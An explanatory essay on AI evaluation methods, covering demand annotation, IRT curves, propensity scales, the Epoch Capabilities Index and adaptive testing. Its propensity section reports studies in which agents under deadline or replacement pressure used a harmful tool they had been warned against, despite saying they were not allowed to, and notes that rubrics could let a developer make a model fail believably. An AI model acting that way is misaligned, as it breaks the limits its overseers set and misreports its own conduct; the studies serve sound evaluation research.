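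Zhou and colleagues also compared the forest with predictors that use no annotation. One used GloVe, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. Another was a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict from an item's text whether the tested model would succeed. A co-author of the study reports in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the forest's AUROC was only marginally higher than the fine-tuned model's on unfamiliar tasks or benchmarks. The difference in calibration was much larger. In the preprint, the forest's expected calibration error was 0.022, against 0.075 for the fine-tuned model.

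The fine-tuned model made more extreme predictions. It predicted at least a 90% chance of success for GPT-4o on about 8,000 items, while the forest did so on about 5,600. For someone deciding whether to trust an AI system with a particular task, this difference matters more than a small gain in AUROC. Once the ratings exist, training the forest takes about four seconds on a laptop chip, while one fine-tuning run takes 300 GPU-hours.

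Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure may come from the AUROC of 0.881 that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o on held-out items from familiar tasks. If so, it is not the share of correct predictions, and it does not apply to new tasks.

### A formula that needs no training

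A forest does not show how it combines the demands. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a simple formula. For each of the 18 dimensions, it converts the gap between the model's ability *a* and the item's demand *d* into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is the IRT curve with a slope of 1 and with the annotated demand in place of the estimated difficulty. The nineteenth value is the chance of guessing the answer, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. The formula then takes a generalized mean of all 19 values:

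S = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r)

The setting r controls how much strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. With r = 1, S is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean, which gives low values more influence. When r is very negative, S is close to the lowest value.

A smaller case has only two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, and a model with an ability of 4 in both. Each item has four answer options. One item requires level 2 for reasoning and level 5 for knowledge, so its three values are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.25. Another requires level 3 for reasoning and level 4 for knowledge, so its values are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.25.

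| Setting | Demands of 2 and 5 | Demands of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 47% | 49% |
| r = 0.25 | 41% | 46% |
| r = 0 | 39% | 45% |

Both items have a total demand of 7, but the uneven one gets a lower prediction, and the gap grows as r falls. This makes sense if one missing ability is enough to cause a failure.

With all 19 values, however, many easy demands can outweigh one that the model is very unlikely to meet. Suppose an item requires level 5 in one dimension, where the model's ability is 2, and level 0 in the other 17, where its ability is 4. The demanding dimension alone implies a 5% chance of success. If the item has four options, the formula predicts 89% with r = 1 and 78% with r = 0. The geometric mean has the opposite problem with open questions. If the answer can't be guessed, one of the 19 values is zero, which makes the prediction zero unless the evaluator replaces that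 value with a small positive number.

The formula can still rank items well, because AUROC depends only on their order. Zhou and colleagues tried three settings and compared ADeLe with two other taxonomies. Bloom's taxonomy, a classic scheme from education, ranks questions in six levels from recalling knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's taxonomy, from 2025, records whether a task involves each of six kinds of work, such as summarizing or reviewing. The average AUROCs were:

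| Taxonomy | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.741 |
| Bloom | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.672 |
| Miller and Tang | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.629 |

The best result, 0.757, is slightly inflated because it is the highest of three settings tried on the same data. But the choice of setting cannot explain ADeLe's lead, because ADeLe is ahead at all three. The averages also weight each model by its accuracy, so stronger models count for more. A plain average over the 15 models at r = 0.25 gives the same order, with 0.741 for ADeLe, 0.686 for Bloom and 0.649 for Miller and Tang.

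The comparison is weaker evidence for these particular 18 dimensions, because ADeLe has far more information than the other two schemes. Bloom's taxonomy provides one rating per item, and Miller and Tang's provides six yes-or-no answers. Neither was designed to predict AI failures. The formula's probabilities are also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.106 at r = 0.25, compared with 0.012 for a forest that uses DeepSeek-V3's ratings on held-out items. An evaluator could use the formula to sort items by likely difficulty, but its output is not a reliable estimate of the success rate.

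### What familiarity, format and length can predict

Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone give an AUROC of 0.742 on held-out items from familiar tasks. None of the three is an ability that benchmarks are meant to test. Zhou and colleagues conclude that popular benchmarks often fail to measure what they are claimed to measure. They say atypicality reflects contamination (test items appearing in the training data), volume reflects extra material that makes a question harder without testing the intended ability, and unguessability reflects answer options that give the solution away.

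The result is a good reason to suspect these features, but it doesn't show that they cause the failures. Longer items may also need more reasoning, and a predictor can use length as a proxy for that. Removing all three features lowers the forest's AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.827, so the other scales carry most of the same information. The forest may also use the features to identify an item's benchmark, and so its likely difficulty. On held-out benchmarks, where this would help less, the three features' AUROC drops to 0.644.

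Task length can be part of what an evaluation should measure. If the target distribution includes day-long projects, a test of short questions leaves out something important. The evaluator has to decide whether length should affect the score and, if not, compare items of similar length.

Demand ratings can help with such decisions by showing what a benchmark mostly requires. Zhou and colleagues rated a dozen benchmarks that people have used to argue about whether language models can reason. One 14-billion-parameter model scored near the ceiling on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, but got 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard part. GSM8K has low reasoning demands, the easy OlymMATH problems are mostly around level 3, and more of the hard ones are at level 4. The three scores are consistent with the model reasoning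 well up to a certain level.

Benchmark labels can also mislead. By these ratings, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is harder than the full GPQA set mainly because it requires more knowledge, and it requires slightly less reasoning. Developers often cite it as evidence of reasoning, but an evaluator who gave it 30% of the weight in a reasoning score would mostly be rewarding knowledge of science.

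Some of these conclusions depend on how the rubrics separate one ability from another. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once there are enough pieces. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume, because adding pieces lengthens the puzzle more than it raises the reasoning level. But keeping a long series of steps in order is arguably part of reasoning, and the ratings cannot settle this disagreement, although they make it easier to see.

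### Is annotation worth the trouble?

The main alternative to annotation is to estimate difficulty from results, as IRT does. Those estimates depend on which models took the test and can change when a new generation of models arrives. Zhou and colleagues point to two factor analyses, which look for a few abilities behind many test scores. The first found three abilities in language models and the second, months later, found one, most likely because they used different samples of models. With annotation, an evaluator can build a model's profile from that model's results alone and rate a new item before any model has tried it.

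This independence is limited because the model that rates the items has its own biases and the profile depends on the mix of items. If items in the chosen benchmarks that demand more reasoning usually also demand more knowledge, even the dominant slices cannot fully separate the two.

Annotation also gives results in terms that people can check. For example, a doctor can dispute the claim that an item needs level-5 knowledge of medicine and that the model's ability is 3. A fine-tuned predictor doesn't give results in such terms. However, a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to make a strong model fail in a believable pattern.

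The data do little to settle which dimensions to use. Prunty and colleagues also use 18 capabilities, but their list includes working memory, which has no scale of its own in ADeLe. When Zhou and colleagues merged their scales into 11 broader ones, the AUROC on held-out benchmarks fell from 0.747 to 0.745. With only six of the original 19 measures, it was 0.742, although measures selected using one set of models or benchmarks may not suit another.

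In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, the co-author defends the longer list because finer scales explain more and require few extra resources. That argument is reasonable for describing a model, but when several scales rise and fall together, there is only weak evidence for attributing a failure to one of them. The co-author also acknowledges in the post that the list lacks abilities AI agents need, such as planning, and that the method assumes advanced AI will not have abilities unlike any known ones. The scales also leave out behavioral tendencies, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures separately.

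More basically, people may misjudge what is hard for an AI. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with about 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times Spelling Bee, which asks for words made from a few given letters. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' miss rates was only 0.28 to 0.42. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong.

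ADeLe can tolerate some mismatch of this kind because it rates what an item requires, not how many people solve it. It does need success to fall as the demand level rises. Among items dominated by one dimension, this held for every dimension except spatial reasoning, and 14 of the 18 correlations had a magnitude above 0.25. The weakest correlations were for spatial reasoning, social knowledge, everyday knowledge and modelling other minds, which many of the benchmarks hardly test.

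Those correlations come from models that are well over a year old. Before relying on the levels for a newer model, an evaluator can rate a sample of items and plot the curves again. If the model solves level-5 items about as often as level-2 items, either the scale has no items hard enough for the model or the rubric describes something that is hard only for people.

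## Choosing situations for measuring how an AI tends to behave

A model that can do a task well may still take reckless risks, flatter its user or give confident answers to questions it can't answer. A systematic tendency of this kind is called a propensity. Evaluators usually report it as a rate, the share of test cases in which the model showed the behaviour. That rate depends on the choice of cases as well as on the model.

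### How the mix changes the rate

Like an average accuracy score, a propensity rate weights each condition by its share of the cases. If a model misbehaves in 40% of high-pressure cases and 2% of ordinary ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 21%. If only one case in a hundred is high-pressure, the rate is about 2.4%. The 21% rate would badly overstate misbehavior for a company whose staff mostly use the model for routine letters, and the 2.4% rate would badly understate it for a company that wants the model for emergencies.

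The mix of situations can also change which of two models looks safer. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents tasks with a safe tool and a harmful one. It told the agents that either tool would finish the task, warned them against the harmful tool, and made the safe tool return an error every time. It then sent up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, for example about a deadline or replacing the agent. Across twelve models, agents used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9% by the last message.

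For GPT-4o the two figures were 4.7% and 46.1%, and for o3-mini, another OpenAI model, they were 15.6% and 33.2%. Mixing the two conditions in different proportions gives:

| Share of tasks with full pressure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 25.4% | 24.4% |
| 100% | 46.1% | 33.2% |

GPT-4o is safer until pressure tasks make up about 46% of the total.

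Pressure may not explain the whole increase. The later figure counts a harmful choice at any point in the run, so an agent has up to 156 turns in which to make one, compared with 12 before the first message. A run of the same length without the messages would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra turns. The wording of the test also affects the results. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warning about the tool's consequences stayed the same.

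An evaluator can rely less on the mix by reporting how much each condition changes the behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces independently, ran 23 models more than 600,000 times, and expressed each feature's effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a behaviour are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the example above, pressure raises the odds from 2/98 to 40/60, so the odds ratio is about 33. If another model misbehaves in 0.5% of ordinary cases and has the same odds ratio, it will misbehave in about 14% of high-pressure cases.

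An odds ratio alone gives no rate, so the evaluator still needs a baseline and a mix of situations. The baselines here are the less reliable part, because Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their tests and changed the workplaces until some appeared. They are more confident about the relative effects. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect. However, they say it is unclear how well even these results carry over to more natural settings.

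### Too much and too little

In the item response theory (IRT) curve for abilities, more ability always raises the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

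Their scale for risk aversion runs from −3, extreme risk-seeking, to +3, extreme caution. The acceptable interval for this item runs from −3 to 1, so only an extreme taste for risk leads to failure on one side, while mild caution is enough on the other. To get the chance of success, they multiply two IRT curves, one for each limit:

p = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − L))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−k(U − θ)))

Here θ is the system's position on the scale, and L and U are the item's lower and upper limits. The first curve brings the chance down when θ is too low, and the second does so when θ is too high. The slope k and the factor A depend on the half-width of the interval, r = (U − L)/2, and on a basic slope a:

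k = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = (1 + e^(−kr))²

With a basic slope of 1, the chances of success on the $30 item are:

| Position θ | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

The adjustments to k and A keep the peak chance of success at 100% and the chance at the limits near 50%, even when the interval is narrow. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A system without that preference should get both right, so a narrow interval should not lower the peak. As a side effect, the method can never place a system exactly at the midpoint of an item it has failed, even if the failure was a slip.

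Some behaviours are a problem in only one direction. For example, a system cannot sabotage a task too little. Removing one of the limits reduces the formula to the ordinary ability curve, so the same method covers these cases.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate a system's position by finding the θ that makes its whole record of successes and failures most likely. If a system usually succeeds on items with an interval of −1 to 3 and usually fails on items with an interval of −3 to 0, its position is probably above 0.

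This position, unlike a raw rate, need not change with the mix of items. A system at 2 has a 17% chance of success on items with an interval of −3 to 1 and an 83% chance on items with an interval of −3 to 3. It would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each and 76% on one with nine wide-interval items for every narrow-interval item. If the curve holds, both tests would place the system at about 2, and an evaluator could then calculate its expected rate for any target distribution.

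### Annotating the acceptable interval

The method needs an interval for every item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote a rubric for each propensity, much like the ADeLe rubrics for demands, and had GPT-4.1 apply it. They prompted the model to start at level 0 and work downwards, judging at each level whether a system with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The last level with a "yes" became the lower limit. The model then worked upwards in the same way to find the upper limit.

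In one item, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the certain $500 is best. GPT-4.1 gave this item an interval of −1 to 3. A strong taste for risk could lead someone to choose the gamble, but a mild one would not, and no amount of caution would lead to a wrong choice.

A single number could not replace the two limits of an item's interval, because items that require exact neutrality and items unrelated to the propensity both have a midpoint of 0. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced the intervals with midpoints in one of their prediction tests, AUROC fell by between 0.009 and 0.017.

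### What the experiments found

The study used about 350 easy questions for each of four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). It tested GPT-4o, o1, and ten open models from six families, including Llama and Qwen. Each model answered once without a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and then with seven system prompts that pushed it towards levels from −3 to +3.

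The estimated positions mostly followed the prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. It was weakest for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9.

The positions measured without a prompt are harder to trust. Without one, Llama 3.2, a small model, came out at −2.79 for risk, close to the extreme of risk-seeking, but at −0.27 when the prompt told it to seek the greatest possible gain unconditionally. A small model may fail items for reasons unrelated to risk, and the method still converts those failures into a position.

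Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They used 360 questions about short texts. The texts did not answer half of the questions, so a model could fail by guessing too readily or by holding back too much. For each model, they trained one random forest on the 18 ADeLe demand levels and another that also used the items' intervals for ultracrepidarianism. Adding these intervals raised the average AUROC from 0.667 to 0.683 across the nine models in their results table, each with three prompts. Adding the intervals for the other three propensities did not raise the average further.

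They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT and the SAT, with twelve models and without the red–blue scale. On new items from benchmarks the forest had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. On benchmarks it had not seen, the gain was 0.019, and ten of the twelve models improved.

Adding propensities to abilities improved prediction a little, mostly on unfamiliar material. The forests used the annotated intervals of the new items, not the positions estimated from the synthetic questions, so the gain is evidence that the intervals contain information about which items a model will fail. According to the abstract, propensities estimated on one benchmark also predict behaviour on held-out tasks, but this comparison does not test whether a model at +2 on one set of items will also be at +2 on another.

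### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026 an overlapping team extended the method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The propensities include impatience for rewards, need for power, conscientiousness, competitiveness and respect for tradition. Specialists in AI, psychology and behavioural science took the definitions from existing research, wrote the rubrics and checked one another's work.

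GPT-4o then generated 8,376 items, set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item has a correct option, a biased option and a distractor that is wrong for another reason. Each is meant to distinguish between systems at two neighbouring levels, such as +1 and +2. The generator stored the target interval for each item, and GPT-5.1 later annotated every item without access to that interval.

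The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Agreement within one level is easy to reach because the battery uses only six different stored intervals, in equal numbers, and four of them are within one level of −2 to 2 at both ends. An annotator who always gave that answer would score 67%. GPT-5.1 scored below this on universalism (54.4%) and benevolence (64.4%), so evaluators should be especially careful with those two scales. Among the largest sets of items, exact agreement ranged from 6.2% for psychopathy to 62.1% for cooperativeness.

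Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this check tests only consistency, because no one knows the true intervals. Language models wrote the items and annotated them from the same rubrics, so a flaw in a rubric could affect both steps without reducing agreement. The team has not yet used the battery to measure any AI system. For now, it is best to treat the battery as trial material and have people check a sample, as with demand ratings.

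### Who decides what is acceptable

Every interval depends on someone's idea of the right choice. The risk rubric counts the option with the highest expected value as correct. This suits a firm that makes thousands of small bets, but a family deciding what to do with its only savings has good reason to give up some expected value for safety. The rubric seems to account for this problem, since its example of a firm choosing between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a higher expected value specifies that the firm doesn't need the money to survive.

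Social propensities are more contentious. In one example for cooperativeness, a colleague asks the system to swap shifts, which would slow its work by 5% and cost it a small bonus. The correct answer is to refuse, because the stated goal is to maximize efficiency and bonuses, but many employers would prefer the swap.

Evaluators can make such disagreements easier to handle by publishing the intervals along with the positions, so that users with other priorities can change the intervals and recalculate. However, the annotation procedure starts from 0 and so normally treats the neutral level as acceptable. A pension fund that wants an adviser between +1 and +2, which excludes 0, would need a different procedure.

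### Do prompted shifts resemble natural ones?

The prompts in these experiments almost gave the model the answers. The +2 prompt for risk told the model to choose the safe option unless the risky one offered a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. A model that follows this instruction will behave much as the rubric describes. The high correlations therefore show that the scale can detect a known shift, which is a useful check, but they provide little evidence about tendencies a model acquires in training.

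Vaguer prompts have had less effect on behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models characters to play, then compared their self-descriptions with their behaviour on four tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Playing a character made the self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But nine models had behaved in ways that didn't match their self-descriptions across separate conversations, and playing a character improved the match for none of them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested a persona with strong self-regulation, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that such personas changed what models said about their self-regulation but not the risks they took in the card game.

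By contrast, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that prompts stating an intention, such as leaning "toward the safer option" when a choice involves risk, produce a broad range of risk-taking. This fits the results of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. Prompts seem to change behaviour most when they tell the model what to do, but such prompts test obedience as much as propensity.

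A better test would use models that differ without prompting. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes that models pick up risk preferences of their own from human writing and feedback. If so, their unprompted positions on one set of items should predict their choices on another.

### From easy questions to real work

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability. Bias and ability are harder to separate in real work. A programming agent may take a risky shortcut because it is biased toward risk, because it failed to detect the danger, or because it can't find a safe solution. Easy questions with stated odds leave out the last two causes.

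*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* cites a large study which found that, even in people, behavioural tests of risk-taking correlate only weakly with one another. An AI's choices between lotteries may therefore be a poor guide to how much risk it takes with a production database.

What a model says about an action can also differ from what it does. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average. Under pressure, they used the tools in 10.5% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the model. A multiple-choice item about a hypothetical dilemma is more like asking models whether they are allowed to use the tools than observing whether they use them.

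Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in work with people or other agents, but they have not tested this. Before using propensities measured on easy questions to choose an agent for such work, an evaluator should compare them with the agent's choices on a sample of that work.

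## Learning which items matter from the scores of many models

Demand levels and acceptable intervals both come from judging an item's content. An evaluator who has results from many models can instead use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. These estimates then serve as weights, so no expert has to rate the items.

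Suppose six models answer three items, with 1 for a correct answer. Model 1 is the weakest overall and model 6 is the strongest.

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items P and Q are about equally difficult, since three models solved each. But only the stronger half of the models solved P, which implies a steep slope. Success on Q depends much less on overall ability, so its slope is shallow. Item R is harder, since only the best model solved it.

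The evaluator doesn't know the models' abilities in advance, so the fit estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The estimates are the values that make the whole table of results most probable under the IRT curve. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the curve to the results of 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. They then kept the items' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimated each new model's ability from its answers.

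### How informative an item is

The usual measure of how much an item helps to place a model on the scale is its Fisher information:

I = a²p(1 − p)

Here a is the item's slope and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. An item with slope 2 and a 50% chance of success gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. An item with slope 1 and a 90% chance of success gives 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five items of the first kind give a standard error of 0.2. The evaluator would need about 278 items of the second kind to get the same standard error.

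Since p depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty, the same item is worth different amounts for different models:

| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information, slope 1 | Information, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The steeper item is more informative near its difficulty, but two units away from that point the shallower item is slightly more informative. An evaluator who expects models of very different strength therefore needs steep items at many levels of difficulty, or some shallow ones.

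This kind of weight reflects how well an item separates the models, not how much the task matters to anyone. If every model a clinic is considering gets 99% of the drug-interaction checks right, those items are almost no help in identifying the better model. The clinic may still want them to count most in its decision, because an error could injure a patient.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for general capability, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

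score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

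Few models have been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of their table was empty. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, the model's capability is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. If an old model scores 50% on the first benchmark and a new model scores 50% on the second, the new model is 20 points more capable, although they share no benchmark.

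The scores leave the zero point and the unit open, as in any IRT model. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes the scale with two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction. For every other model, the published interval describes its position relative to them.

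Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is mathematically correct, because anyone could stretch the upper half of the scale and adjust the curve to match without changing any prediction. The models would stay in the same order, but whether progress appears to have sped up might change.

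### How much each benchmark counts in the index

Epoch AI doesn't publish a list of weights, but the formulas imply them. Each benchmark has a fitted noise level σ, and if a model's expected score is μ, its actual scores have a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). One more point of capability raises the expected score by αμ(1 − μ). Dividing this gain by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives the benchmark's approximate information about the model:

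I ≈ α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²)

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model whose ability matches their shared difficulty. The formula does not include the number of items in a benchmark, so a benchmark with 3,000 items outweighs one with 30 only if its scores are less noisy, its slope is steeper or its difficulty is closer to the model's ability.

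A benchmark also gives less information about a model as its score approaches 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. These estimates assume the same noise at every score, which the essay warns is a poor fit near the extremes. With Epoch AI's formula, in which noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, the uncertainty would grow by a factor of about 2.3 from 50% to 95%, instead of 5.3.

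The fit can only give weight to benchmarks that Epoch AI includes. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so models can still improve on them. It adds some older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings from head-to-head comparisons, such as WebDev Arena. A model is included only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. These rules are sensible, but deciding what counts as "diverse" or "economically valuable" takes considerable judgement, so another team could apply the same rules and choose different benchmarks.

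Anthropic has its own version of the index. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organization, says that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that too few results link these to public ones for its scores to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In November 2026, METR, an evaluation organization, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that the index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

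### One ability or several

A single number for each model predicts its scores well on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and found an average R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" for the pattern that general capability doesn't explain.

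The fit is worse when people take the tests too. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) put nine groups of people on the scale, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. For its one-axis index, the lab dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for people, which improved the fit by removing evidence against a single axis.

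The lab then kept all the benchmarks and fitted four axes, which predicted left-out scores far better than one axis did. But only 6% of the cells in its table were filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

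Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided the problem of empty cells by running every model on every item. Their dataset, WILD, has the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. It allows a fairer comparison between the one-dimensional curve and a multidimensional one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ₀ + k₁θ₁ + … + kₙθₙ − b)))

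Here θ₀ is a general ability that every item draws on. The other θs are more specific abilities, and the loadings k₁ to kₙ are the item's weights for them. Fitting the model estimates the loadings from the answers, so nobody has to say in advance what the specific abilities are.

In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues fitted the item values on 55 models and treated the other 10 as new. They then used the fitted curve to predict each new model's accuracy on some tasks from its answers to a few items from other tasks. When the method chose items adaptively for each model, the multidimensional curve's average error on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 points after 128. Some of this error is unavoidable because the accuracies being predicted were themselves measured on 128 items per task, and chance alone shifts such a score by up to about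 3.5 points on average.

The multidimensional curve did better than the one-dimensional one, but not in every case. When all models answered the same selected items, the two curves performed about equally until the set reached 32 items. Their performance was also much closer when predicting new items from tasks that the model had already sampled. With 1,024 selected items, a separate regression for each task did better than either curve. The specific abilities seem to help most when an evaluator has a moderate number of items and wants to predict performance on other kinds of task.

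The tasks were new to the 10 test models, but the fit had already used the other 55 models' answers to them. The study therefore shows how well a few items predict a new model's results on known tasks, but it doesn't show that the method could predict results on a task no model has tried. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested similar results for them.

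WILD also shows that the number of items is a poor measure of the computation an evaluation needs. For GPT-4o, an average item about errors in data tables uses 60 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's expected usefulness by its expected number of tokens and chose the items with the highest ratio. If the item with information 1.0 takes 3,000 tokens and the item with 0.09 takes 50, the second gives over five times as much information per token. This rule cut the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the items that use the fewest tokens did not work well.

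### Choosing the next item from the last answer

How much information an item provides depends on the model's ability, so no fixed set of items is best for every model. Fluid Benchmarking, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, starts every model with the same item. After each answer, it re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that level, until it reaches the item limit. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item.

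Hofmann and colleagues tried this on successive versions of six models saved during training. To check whether the scores meant anything beyond one benchmark, they used each model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability. They also measured how erratically the scores jumped between one saved version and the next. Lower is better in both cases:

| Method | Error in rank, 10 items | Error in rank, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
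|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, almost all of the small improvement in ranking comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability. Choosing items adaptively adds little to the ranking but halves the fluctuation. Adaptive choice would therefore be more useful to a developer checking whether the latest week of training helped than to someone ranking finished models on a large test.

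The method can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings, reaching that precision took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

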